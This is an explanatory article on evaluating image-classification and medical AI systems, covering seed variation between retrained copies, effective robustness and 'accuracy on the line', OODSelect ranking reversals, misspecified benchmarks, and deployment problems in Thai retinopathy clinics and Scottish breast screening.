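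Retrained copies differed more on shifted test sets. Jordan trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18 on ImageNet and estimated a true spread of 0.034 points on ImageNet, 0.071 on ImageNetV2, and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings. With a spread of 0.257 points, a group of 50 copies will typically include two that differ by more than a point. This supports the main claim of D'Amour and colleagues, with far more copies and with the noise removed. Jordan could not explain why the spread grows with the shift.

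By the same reasoning, if the average accuracy on ObjectNet is $p$ and the test has $n$ pictures, the noise can't exceed $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 18,574 pictures, the limit is 0.32 points for ResNet-50 and 0.37 for BiT. BiT's spread of 0.5 is above its limit, so at least some of it probably reflects real differences between the copies. ResNet-50's spread of 0.2 is below its limit, so noise could account for all of it.

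### Ten copies on a new retinal camera

D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic retinopathy and tested them on images from five types of camera. Four of the types had supplied training images, and the fifth was held out of training. The copies' AUCs varied more on the held-out camera type than on the standard test.

Some of that extra spread was expected, because the held-out camera had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so it would be about 3.6 times larger on the held-out camera even if its images were no different from the rest. The researchers therefore tested whether the spread was larger than the smaller sample alone would produce, and got $z = 2.47$. If $z$ follows the usual bell curve, chance alone would give a value that high about once in 150 tries.

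All ten copies graded the same images, so differences between patients can't explain why one copy did better than another. But those differences may explain why the copies disagreed more on this camera, for example if its patients had milder disease. Testing on one held-out camera can't show whether other new cameras would have the same effect. The standard deviation of ten scores is also imprecise.

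Two of the copies were calibrated similarly on the familiar cameras but differently on the new one. At the same operating threshold, they could therefore flag different numbers of eyes on that camera, even if their AUCs were equal.

D'Amour and Heller note that the retinal model came from a research procedure and was not a finished medical product. Developers of a finished product might have tested it on more than randomly held-out images.

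### A permutation test for skin types

In a similar experiment on photographs of skin conditions, overall accuracy was stable across the copies, but accuracy within each skin type varied more. Because each skin-type group is smaller than the whole test set, its scores would vary more even if skin type made no difference. D'Amour and colleagues used a permutation test to account for this.

The test checks whether the copies vary more on one skin type than on an equally large random group of images. It keeps the copies' answers fixed, shuffles the skin-type labels among the images, and recalculates the spread for each group. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles in which the spread was at least as large as the real one. For example, if 120 of 1,000 shuffles meet that condition, the p-value is 0.12.

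The researchers described their p-values as exploratory, and the groups were small. The results are a good reason to repeat the test with more patients, but they don't establish that the seed matters more for some skin types than for others. Some skin types may also be mislabeled, according to D'Amour and Heller, because laypeople trained by dermatologists estimated them from photographs. Such errors would make any real difference between the groups harder to detect.

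Shuffling the labels can also mislead because copies disagree more on difficult images. A group with many such images can have an unusually large spread even if no copy is really better than another. A stricter version keeps the labels fixed and shuffles the answers among the copies, separately for each image. Each group then keeps its mix of easy and hard images, so the test shows whether some copies are consistently better on that group.

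### Replications from 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent example is again about retinopathy. In *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026) trained four copies of a grading network on APTOS, a collection of retinal photographs from several clinics and cameras. They tested the copies on 366 other APTOS images and on Messidor-2, whose 1,744 images all came from one model of Topcon camera. They measured agreement with the reference grades by weighted kappa, which penalizes large errors more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

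| | APTOS | Messidor-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa, average of four copies | 0.882 | 0.410 |
| Standard deviation between copies | 0.009 | 0.057 |

On Messidor-2, the copies' sensitivity for disease that needs a referral ranged from 16% (about 73 of the 457 cases) to 35% (160 cases). The standard deviation was eight percentage points, and noise of the kind Jordan describes would produce at most about two, so the copies really did differ.

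Part of the difference may come from the threshold. The researchers found that one copy they examined closely gave Messidor-2 images very low risks. With a new threshold, its sensitivity rose from 35% to 68%, while its specificity fell from 97% to 78%. When scores are so far below the threshold, small shifts between copies can change many answers. The experiment can't show how much of the problem the camera caused, because the patients and perhaps the grading rules also differed between the two collections.

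Studies of segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ or tumour, mostly show the same pattern. They measure overlap with an expert's outline by the Dice score, where 1 is a perfect match. *Efficient and real-time polyp segmentation* reports a standard deviation between five copies of 0.005 to 0.006 on familiar data sets and 0.014 to 0.020 on two unfamiliar ones. In *AdaSwitch3D*, the spread on breast scans from hospitals that were new to the model was 0.044 to 0.057, larger than most of the differences between the methods compared. The method that scored best with the first seed scored worse than several others with a different seed.

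But the seed doesn't always matter this much. *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit* compares two systems for outlining brain tumours on scans from Africa. For the tumour core, copies with different seeds differed by as much as the two systems did. For the whole tumour, the effect of the seed was far smaller than the gap between the systems, so a single copy of each would probably have ranked them correctly.

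### How many copies to train

A few copies are enough to show that a score is unstable, but not to measure how unstable it is. The second column below gives a 95% interval for the true standard deviation when the measured one is 1 point, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. The third column gives the chance of catching at least one bad copy if one in five is bad.

| Copies | True standard deviation | Chance of catching a bad copy |
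|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5–6.3 points | 49% |
| 5 | 0.6–2.9 points | 67% |
| 10 | 0.7–1.8 points | 89% |
| 20 | 0.8–1.5 points | 99% |

Five copies are a reasonable minimum for estimating average performance, and ten are better if the spread between copies matters, as it does on a held-out device. When full retraining is impractical, repeating only the last training stage is still worthwhile, as long as the results are reported with a note that all copies share the same pretraining.

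Comparing two models also takes more than one copy of each. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add the variation between seeds to the usual standard error. If $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the standard deviations between copies of models A and B, and the tester averages over $k$ copies of each, their formula becomes

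$$SE^2 = SE_{\text{test}}^2 + \frac{\delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2}{k} .$$

If scores vary between retrained copies of a model with a standard deviation of one point, testing one copy of each model gives a standard error of at least 1.4 points for the difference between them, however large the test set. Model A must then lead by about 2.3 points for the chance that B is really as good or better to drop below 5%. With five copies of each, a lead of about one point is enough.

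The one-point figure may be too pessimistic for large test sets. Sanchez and colleagues took it from earlier studies with only 16 to 188 test cases, where much of the spread could be noise that $SE_{\text{test}}$ already covers. They say the variation may be smaller on larger test sets, but they expect it to remain substantial in some subgroups.

### Results belong to the tested copy

The average score over several copies estimates how well the next copy will do, so it describes the training procedure. But a clinic uses one copy, which may be better or worse than average. A useful report gives every copy's score on each camera, along with the average and standard deviation, and marks the copy the developer will release.

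The developer should choose that copy by a rule fixed before the final test. Otherwise the published score may come from the copy that scored highest by chance. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* has an AUC of 0.961 in its main table, the best of five copies. The average was 0.934, which the paper rightly uses as the expected performance. The copy behind Boumeshed and colleagues' main results also turned out to be the best of four on Messidor-2, so most retrained copies would score lower.

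Every copy has to go through the shifted tests too. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) compares three seeds on the standard test but uses only one on images from other collections. The spread on the standard test was less than one point of accuracy, but that is weak evidence of how the other two seeds would have done on those images.

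Recording the seed is not enough to identify the tested copy. Boumeshed and colleagues retrained their network with the same seed in a separate session, and its kappa on Messidor-2 was 0.442 instead of 0.455. The developer needs to keep the trained model file and check that the clinic receives that exact file. If the developer retrains the model, even with the same data and code, the new copy needs its own test on each camera.

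A hospital that buys a finished system usually can't retrain it, but it can test the copy it receives and ask the developer how much other copies varied. The developer can also reduce the variation by averaging the outputs of several copies and releasing them together as one system. In the studies that Sanchez and colleagues collected, averaging cut the standard deviation of the AUC from 0.024 to 0.005 on a lymph node task and from 0.022 to 0.012 on a pancreatic cancer task. The combined system has to be tested as a whole, with its own operating threshold, because averaging changes the scores.

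## Whether scores on one test set predict scores on another

Few buyers can test every model on their own pictures, so many start from a published ranking on a standard test set such as ImageNet. The ranking helps only if the models at the top also do best on the buyer's pictures. Large comparisons from 2020 and 2021 suggested that they usually do, but newer work has found big groups of pictures on which the higher-ranked models do worse.

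### Effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of two models that are hard to compare. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is better on both tests, but its score drops 14 points and A's drops only five. To judge whether A's small drop is unusual, the tester needs to know how much scores drop for ordinary models with the same standard accuracy.

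The tester therefore runs many ordinary models on both tests and fits a line that predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues first converted each accuracy $p$ to its logit, the logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$. On this scale, an improvement from 80% to 90% counts as much as one from 50% to 69%, because both multiply the odds by 2.25. If $x$ is the standard accuracy and $\beta(x)$ the predicted shifted accuracy, the line is

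$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x) = a + b\,\operatorname{logit}(x).$$

A model's effective robustness is its actual shifted accuracy minus the predicted one:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big).$$

Suppose the fit gives $a = -0.69$ and $b = 1$, which means the shifted test halves a model's odds of being right. Model A has odds of 4 to 1 on the standard test, so the line predicts 2 to 1, or 66.7%. For model B, it predicts 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%.

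| | Standard accuracy | Predicted shifted accuracy | Actual shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 66.7% | 75% | +8.3 points |
| Model B | 90% | 81.8% | 76% | −5.8 points |

A buyer whose pictures all resemble the shifted test should still pick B, which gets slightly more of them right. Effective robustness is more useful to developers, because if A's 8.3 points come from a new training method, that method might also help a model that starts at 90%.

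A method can have positive effective robustness and still be useless, because it may lower accuracy on both the standard and shifted test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also calculate relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy from adding the method to a given model. For example, some networks are trained on pictures with tiny changes designed to fool them. On a test that counts a network's worst answer among neighbouring video frames, these networks averaged 6.7 points above the line, but the ResNet-50 versions averaged 8.5 points lower than ResNet-50 without this training.

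The line also depends on which ordinary models define it. Taori and colleagues used networks trained only on ImageNet. ImageNet is not an in-distribution test for an encoder trained on billions of web pictures, so the encoder's distance from the line may partly reflect how similar each test set is to its training data.

### 204 models on ObjectNet and other test sets

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They used 78 standard models, ranging from AlexNet to EfficientNet, to fit lines relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy on each shifted test set. For ObjectNet, they measured both accuracies on the 113 classes the two datasets share, and the line explained 95% of the variation in ObjectNet accuracy ($r^2 = 0.95$). The figure was close to 100% for ImageNetV2 and 83% for the noisiest of the four newly collected sets, a small set of video frames. The standard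 models were therefore ranked in nearly the same order on ObjectNet as on ImageNet, although they were much less accurate on ObjectNet.

The high $r^2$ partly reflects the wide range of models. AlexNet is so much weaker than EfficientNet that it would score lower on almost any test. A buyer usually chooses among models with similar scores. If the scatter around the line stays the same but the standard deviation of the candidates' ImageNet accuracies is a quarter as large, $r^2$ falls from 0.95 to about 0.54. Assuming bell-shaped scores, if two models are picked at random, the one that scores higher on ImageNet would also score higher on ObjectNet about 93% of the time in the full range and 76% of the time in the narrower one.

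The collection also included 86 models trained or designed specifically for robustness. On newly collected pictures, most of them scored close to the line. The main exceptions were models trained on far more data, and their gains were small. An EfficientNet trained with 300 million extra pictures lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, while the line predicted a loss of 8.6. This 1.1-point gain is only slightly larger than the margin of error for a single score on 10,000 pictures, which is about 0.8 points. Another network trained on the same 300 million pictures scored 0.2 points below the line.

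Training on more pictures of the same kind did not lift networks above the line relating scores on one test set to scores on the other. Networks trained on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet were less accurate but stayed on the line. The researchers suggest that the variety or quality of the extra data may matter more than the amount.

Newer encoders can fall much further from such a line. In the 2025 linear-probe scores given earlier, DINOv3 beats DINOv2 by only 1.1 points on ImageNet but by 12.6 points on ObjectNet. On a line with a slope of one, the ImageNet gain would predict a rise of about two points. Someone choosing between the two by ImageNet score would have picked the better model but would not have known how large its lead on ObjectNet was.

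### Distorted pictures as a substitute

Collecting new photographs is expensive, so developers often test robustness on digitally distorted ones. Taori and colleagues checked whether models that did unusually well on distorted pictures also did so on ImageNetV2. Among the models with special training or extra data, the correlation between the two kinds of effective robustness was 0.24 for common distortions such as noise and blur, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. For tiny changes designed to fool the network, the correlation was −0.05.

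The two kinds of robustness may still be related despite these low figures. Hardly any model had much effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so there was little variation to predict, and part of it was noise. Some individual distortions, such as brightness changes, were better predictors than the average over all distortions. However, training on pictures with altered brightness did not move networks far above the line on newly collected photographs.

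Training on distorted pictures can help with some natural shifts. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, combining two such methods put a network 11.2 points above the line. A vendor's claim that a system withstands blur and noise is therefore weak evidence about a new camera, and the buyer still has to test the system on that camera's pictures.

### Accuracy on the line

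In 2021, John Miller and colleagues gave the regular pattern its name in *Accuracy on the Line*. In the definition that later researchers take from their paper, there are constants $a$ and $\epsilon$ such that every model $f$ satisfies

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big) - a\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)\big)\right| \le \epsilon .$$

The probit function, $\Phi^{-1}$, converts an accuracy to a position on a bell curve and works much like the logit. If $\epsilon$ is small, all the models lie close to one line. A positive $a$ means models with higher standard accuracy also have higher shifted accuracy.

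Models with higher accuracy on a standard test usually also had higher accuracy on shifted tests. Many researchers concluded that spurious correlations were probably rare in practice, and that improving standard accuracy would probably be enough to improve shifted accuracy. They reasoned that a model relying on a spurious correlation should gain accuracy on the standard test and lose it on a shifted test where the correlation no longer holds. If that happened often, the models that did best on the standard test would not usually do best on the shifted one.

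*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a suite of seven datasets that each contain several kinds of data. The paper compared ordinary training with methods designed to cope with unfamiliar data, and found that ordinary training did as well when everything was carefully tuned, which fits this view.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), however, reports exceptions in which models with higher standard accuracy had lower shifted accuracy. These appeared when the researchers compared a more diverse selection of models.

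### How OODSelect searches for reversals

Models that score higher on the standard test can also score higher on a shifted test set as a whole, yet score lower on a group that makes up most of its pictures. Suppose model P scores 80% on the standard test and model Q scores 90%, and a tester runs both on 100 shifted pictures of two kinds.

| | 60 pictures of the first kind | 40 pictures of the second kind | All 100 |
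|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 42 right (70%) | 20 right (50%) | 62% |
| Model Q | 36 right (60%) | 34 right (85%) | 70% |

Q scores higher overall but ten points lower on 60% of the pictures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for finding such groups when nobody has labelled them. It searches for pictures that reverse the ranking of many models, whereas Domino and similar methods audit a single model.

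They train hundreds or thousands of models on the same data, varying the architecture, the pretraining and the training settings. For each model, they record its accuracy on the standard test and which shifted pictures it got right. They then fix a number of pictures, $S$, and search for the $S$ shifted pictures on which the models' accuracy has the lowest correlation with their standard accuracy.

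Trying every possible group would take far too long. OODSelect instead gives each picture $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimize

$$\operatorname{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}},\, \mathrm{acc}^{\,s}_{\text{shifted}}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2 .$$

The first term is the correlation across models, with the shifted accuracy calculated from the weighted pictures. The second term keeps the total weight close to $S$. When the search ends, most weights are near 0 or 1, and the pictures with weights near 1 form the group. The researchers repeat the search for different values of $S$. They call a correlation of −0.3 or lower a reversal and recommend using the largest group that meets this threshold.

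The table shows the largest such group for six shifted image sets. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models, so a few extreme scores affect it less.

| Shifted test set | Models trained | Largest group with a reversal | Correlation, all pictures | Correlation, group | Rank correlation, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new source | 1,800 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
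| Lymph node slides, hospital 5 | 944 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Photographs from LabelMe | 4,200 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Lymph node slides, hospital 4 | 944 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camera-trap photographs | 2,980 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of animals and objects | 2,804 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that outliers don't drive the results, which holds for the chest X-rays but not for the sketches or the slides from hospital 5. In those two groups the rank correlation is positive, meaning models with higher standard accuracy still tended to do better, so a few extreme models probably produced the negative correlation.

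A correlation just below −0.3 is also a weak reversal. In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75% of the new data. The correlations for groups of those sizes don't show this. With bell-shaped scores and a correlation of −0.3, the model with the higher standard accuracy would still score higher on the group in about 40% of comparisons. The smaller groups of chest X-rays are much stronger evidence. For a group of 40,000 X-rays, or 56% of the set, the correlation was −0.97 and the rank correlation −0.98, so the ranking was almost completely reversed.

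### Reversed rankings on chest X-rays

The models in the chest X-ray experiment had to decide whether an image showed any abnormality. They were trained on four public collections. The shifted test set was a fifth collection, MIMIC-CXR, with 71,433 images from a single institution. In the group of 55,000, the correlation was negative, though the paper gives two values, −0.46 and −0.60.

A model that scores lower than another on 77% of the images must score much higher on the rest to have the better overall score. If it is one point worse on those 55,000 images but one point better on the whole set, it must be about 7.7 points better on the remaining 16,433.

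A general tendency for models with higher standard accuracy to call more X-rays abnormal can't explain the reversal. If it did, those models would gain accuracy on diseased patients and lose it on healthy ones, and the search would pick out mostly healthy patients. But 39% of the selected X-rays had no finding, compared with 38% of the full set.

The researchers also say that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions (diseases of the lining around the lungs) and on those with an enlarged central chest area. Their evidence is indirect. They compared how often each condition appeared in the selected group and in the full set. The label "Pleural Other", for example, rose from 61% in the full set to 68% in the selected group. These patients could be somewhat more common in the selected group without causing the reversal. A more convincing test would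 check whether the better models do worse on all patients with a pleural condition, selected or not.

The percentages for the selected group, 39% with no finding and 68% with a pleural condition, add up to 107%. If an X-ray with no finding can't also show a pleural condition, the two figures can't both be shares of the same images.

### Whether chance could produce the reversals

Like the searches for weak groups described earlier, OODSelect could find a group by luck. If the models answered every picture by tossing a coin, about half of the pictures would have a negative correlation with standard accuracy by chance. A group made from the most negative ones would show a strong reversal, but new models would show a correlation around zero on the same group.

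Salaudeen and colleagues tested for this by splitting the models at random. They used 60% to search for the group, 20% to tune the search and 20% to calculate the final correlations. The reversals appeared in models not used in the search, so this kind of luck can't explain the strong ones.

Models with similar architectures might still share quirks, so the researchers repeated the experiment with different model families in the search and the final test, for instance using ResNets in only one of the two. On the chest X-rays, the reversal weakened but did not disappear. Random groups of pictures generally kept the positive correlation of the full set, so a smaller test set does not by itself create a reversal.

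To check whether OODSelect merely collects difficult pictures, the researchers also looked at the pictures that the most models got wrong. They report correlations near zero for these, but in their detailed results, the rank correlation for the 2,500 hardest patches from hospital 5 was −0.74, compared with +0.26 for OODSelect's own group of that size. Difficulty may therefore explain some of the reversal at that hospital.

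These checks all test new models on the same pictures, so they don't show that a new set of chest X-rays would contain a similar group, or that anyone could recognize its members in advance. As with groups discovered in a single model's errors, the next step would be to find a rule that describes the group and apply it to new patients.

A reversal that holds up on new models can also come from differences or errors in labeling rather than a spurious correlation. The chest X-ray collections differ in their annotation guidelines, so a model that has learned the training collections' criteria for "no finding" very well may disagree more often with labels from an institution that uses different criteria. Wrong labels have a similar effect, because a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong. Camera-trap images are prone to this because the cameras take several frames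 in a row, and all of them get the same label even if the animal has left the picture.

Results from vision-language models help distinguish between these explanations. When the researchers tested such models without training them on the task, the correlations on the selected pictures were positive for all five image collections, and 0.94 for the chest X-rays. If most of the selected X-rays had wrong labels, the better vision-language models should have scored lower on them too. The result fits better with the explanation that the other models learned something from the training collections, possibly a spurious correlation or a labelling habit. The researchers warn that the result doesn't prove vision-language models are robust, because these models may already have been trained on all of the pictures.

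Salaudeen and colleagues write in the preprint that accuracy on the line is "often" an artifact of pooling different kinds of picture. In the conference version, they write that it "can be" one, which is closer to what the experiments support.

### Test sets that leave the shortcut intact

In a companion paper, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) give another reason to distrust the line. They argue that many shifted test sets do not break the spurious correlations they are supposed to test, and they call such test sets misspecified.

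Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) explains the idea with the chest drains that indicated a collapsed lung in the X-rays discussed earlier. Suppose one model uses only the lung and is right 85% of the time at every hospital, while a second uses only the presence of a drain. If the drain gives the right answer 90% of the time at the hospital that supplied the training images and 87% of the time at a new hospital, the second model scores higher on both the original test and the shifted one, despite relying on a shortcut. The first model scores higher only at a hospital where the drain is right less than 85% of the time.

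For a test to be useful, the misleading link between feature and label must therefore reverse, or become weak enough that relying on it lowers accuracy overall. Three of the same researchers had stated this condition in an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*. They showed mathematically that test sets with such a reversal don't have a strong positive correlation between standard and shifted accuracy, so a test set with accuracy on the line fails the condition.

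ColoredMNIST is a set of handwritten digits in which colour is a clue to the label. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a version in which colour points to the right label in two groups of pictures and to the wrong one in a third. The usual training methods kept high accuracy on the first two groups but did poorly on the third. When the researchers added another group with the link between colour and label reversed, the worst result came much closer to the typical one. Such a test is therefore harder when the training data contain no examples that contradict the colour clue.

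Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found that most of the DomainBed and WILDS data sets they examined showed accuracy on the line. All six complete test sets in the OODSelect table would fail by the same standard, since their correlations are 0.80 or higher. The revised abstract of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for data from events, such as a pandemic, that change the usual links between features and labels.

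"Misspecified" is a fair description only if the purpose is to test for shortcuts. The model that looks for drains would be the more accurate one in a hospital where nearly every patient with a collapsed lung already has a drain. Some researchers argue that a correlation that holds everywhere isn't spurious. But average accuracy over all patients gives little weight to the untreated ones, for whom the answer matters most.

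Accuracy on the line suggests that a test set doesn't penalize shortcuts, but its absence doesn't prove that the test set does, because it can have other causes, such as noisy labels. A developer who picks test sets because better models do worse on them may end up with badly labelled pictures.

ObjectNet assigned objects to rooms at random to stop models from using the background to identify the object, yet the 78 standard models' scores on the two test sets still fell close to a line. A likely reason is that the models all relied on backgrounds to a similar extent, so removing this information lowered every score without changing the ranking much. If so, a test can expose a weakness that all current models share without helping anyone choose between them.

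### From ImageNet to six practical tasks

Developers also use ImageNet scores to choose a network for transfer learning, which means training it further for a different task, such as grading retinopathy. A higher ImageNet score is a less reliable guide to how well a network will do on a different task than to how well it will do the same task on new pictures.

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) took 19 networks with ImageNet accuracies between 57% and 83% and trained each further on six practical tasks, tuning the training settings extensively for each network. Over the whole range, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy generally did better on the new tasks, but this advantage mostly disappeared among those above 70%. The last column below gives the fitted line's predicted gain for ten more points of ImageNet accuracy, with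 each task's measure on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain for ten more ImageNet points |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins in images of human cells | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| Melanoma in skin photographs | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Disease in cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Retinopathy in retinal photographs | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.0 |

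The correlations would be smaller across a narrower range of models even if nothing else changed, so the gains in the last column are better evidence. Small test sets, such as the retinal test with only 732 images, add noise to both columns.

For four of the tasks, Fang and colleagues could use the leaderboards of public competitions to check whether results were flat because the networks had already reached the highest possible score. On the retinopathy task, there was still room for improvement, as the winning entry had a weighted kappa of 0.936, while Fang and colleagues' improved versions of three networks scored 0.890 to 0.896. Varying the colours and geometry of the training pictures raised kappa by about 0.03, but choosing ResNet-152 over the smaller ResNet-50 did not raise it.

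An earlier study found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy consistently did better on 12 other data sets. Fang and colleagues traced the pictures in all 12 to the web, the source of ImageNet's pictures too. They suggest that ImageNet accuracy may predict success on other web pictures better than on medical or scientific ones. Their six tasks are too few to establish this, and the camera-trap result shows that better networks sometimes help on pictures from other sources.

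These findings don't contradict accuracy on the line, because further training on the new task can make up for differences between the networks. They are also getting old, since the newest of the 19 networks dates from 2022 and many developers now start from large encoders that learned from far more varied pictures. Fang and colleagues tested one network based on CLIP, with 85.4% on ImageNet, which beat the others on the camera traps. But they also varied its training pictures more, so the comparison doesn't show how much the network itself contributed.

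### How a buyer can use a ranking

A ranking on a standard test is a reasonable basis for a shortlist. A system that scores 20 points below the others on a similar task is unlikely to be the best choice for the buyer's pictures. Small differences at the top of the ranking are much less informative, both for the reasons given above and because retrained copies of one model can differ by similar amounts on pictures from a new camera.

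The ranking also doesn't show how far the scores will fall. In the worked example, every ordinary model's odds of a correct answer halved on the shifted test. The order stayed the same, but a model with 90% accuracy dropped to about 82%, which may be too low for the buyer's purpose. In medicine, the buyer also needs each system's sensitivity on the new camera, which a ranking by accuracy doesn't show. According to Stanford HAI, the research behind the misspecification argument does not yet cover how measures other than accuracy behave.

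The next step is to test the shortlisted systems on the buyer's own pictures, using the same patients for each system. The paired comparison described earlier for scanners works here too. It makes sense to include a lower-ranked system as well, because if all the candidates have nearly the same standard accuracy, the buyer can't see whether a higher rank goes with better or worse results on these pictures.

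Before looking at the scores, the buyer should choose a few groups in which a shortcut would fail, such as patients with a collapsed lung and no drain. If system A scores higher overall but system B finds many more of these untreated cases, the choice depends on how the hospital will use the system. A may be good enough for checking that drains are in place, but B is better for raising an alarm in the emergency department, despite its lower overall score.

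## What happens when the system is in use

A system that did well on the buyer's own pictures can still do worse in daily use, because staff take pictures in a hurry and in bad light, and technicians upgrade the cameras.

### Refused photographs in Thai clinics

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020) is an early account of the first problem. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses in 11 clinics in Thailand that were trying out Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients. Nurses normally sent photographs of patients' eyes to a specialist elsewhere and waited up to ten weeks for an answer. The AI could answer in under ten minutes, with an accuracy above 90%.

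In the clinics, however, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images without grading them. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject any below a certain quality. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, so some pictures came out blurred or partly dark.

Patients whose images the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who couldn't take time off work or had no car. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images that they believed showed a healthy eye, and some lost time retaking or editing images. The system also had to upload each image, and one nurse said that a slow connection had limited the clinic to ten patients in the first two hours.

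The researchers changed the procedure during the study. Eye specialists began to review refused images together with the patient's records, and the clinics stopped automatically referring every patient whose image was refused (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared some patients an unnecessary trip without any change to the model.

An earlier test, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), used 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all of them gradable, so it could not have predicted the refusals. Splitting the results by camera model might not have helped much either, since lighting varied from clinic to clinic.

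Accuracy in the field can still be high. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 Thai patients between December 2018 and March 2020, with specialists checking every image. The system was 94.7% accurate for vision-threatening retinopathy, but 31.5% of the patients were referred for retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina, ungradable images or poor eyesight. A clinic could not have planned for that many appointments from the accuracy alone.

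Other systems have also been less accurate than expected. The University of Washington's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently* describes a 2021 comparison of seven retinopathy algorithms on images from nearly 24,000 veterans at two American health systems. The algorithms did not perform as well as their makers claimed.

Poor images are still a problem, as Sam and colleagues found in Liberia. According to The Hospitalist's report on AI screening in primary care at Temple University in Philadelphia, photographers need monitoring as well as initial training to avoid ungradable images. The same camera can therefore have very different refusal rates depending on who takes the images.

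### A software upgrade on the same X-ray machines

Breast screening provides an example of a change in the device itself. Researchers in north-east Scotland ran Mia, a commercial AI reader made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 stored screening examinations from April 2016 to March 2019. All five X-ray units were Hologic Selenia Dimensions machines. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from four manufacturers' machines, including Hologic's, but had not evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions.

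At the threshold fixed before the study, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Yet Mia's AUC was 0.95, so it ranked the women well and the main problem was the threshold. Kheiron used some of the examinations to set a new threshold for the site.

With the new threshold in place, Mia's recall rate jumped on four of the X-ray units, at a different time on each. The image headers showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the unit's software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

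| | Version 1.7 | Version 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, monthly recall rate | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First human reader, monthly recall rate | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| First human reader, sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| First human reader, specificity | 95.1% | 95.6% |

Mia itself did not change during the study. A change in the patients probably did not cause the jumps, because the jumps followed the upgrade dates and the human reader's results stayed about the same.

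Kheiron then set separate thresholds for the two software versions, 0.2712 and 0.4319. Even with these thresholds, Mia's recall rate on examinations not used to set them was 13.0%, more than twice the first human reader's 5.4%. Its sensitivity was 91.4%, against 86.1% for the reader, counting only cancers that the screening service had found. Mia would also have recalled 47 of 138 women whose cancers were found between screening rounds.

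A test by device model would have missed the upgrade because all the images came from one model. About 18% of the examinations took place after the upgrade. If Mia's typical recall rates were 11% before and 30% after, the average over the whole period would be about 14%, which looks only slightly high. Splitting the results by individual machine would not have solved this, since four of the five machines had run both versions. A test completed before the upgrade would have contained no version 1.8 images.

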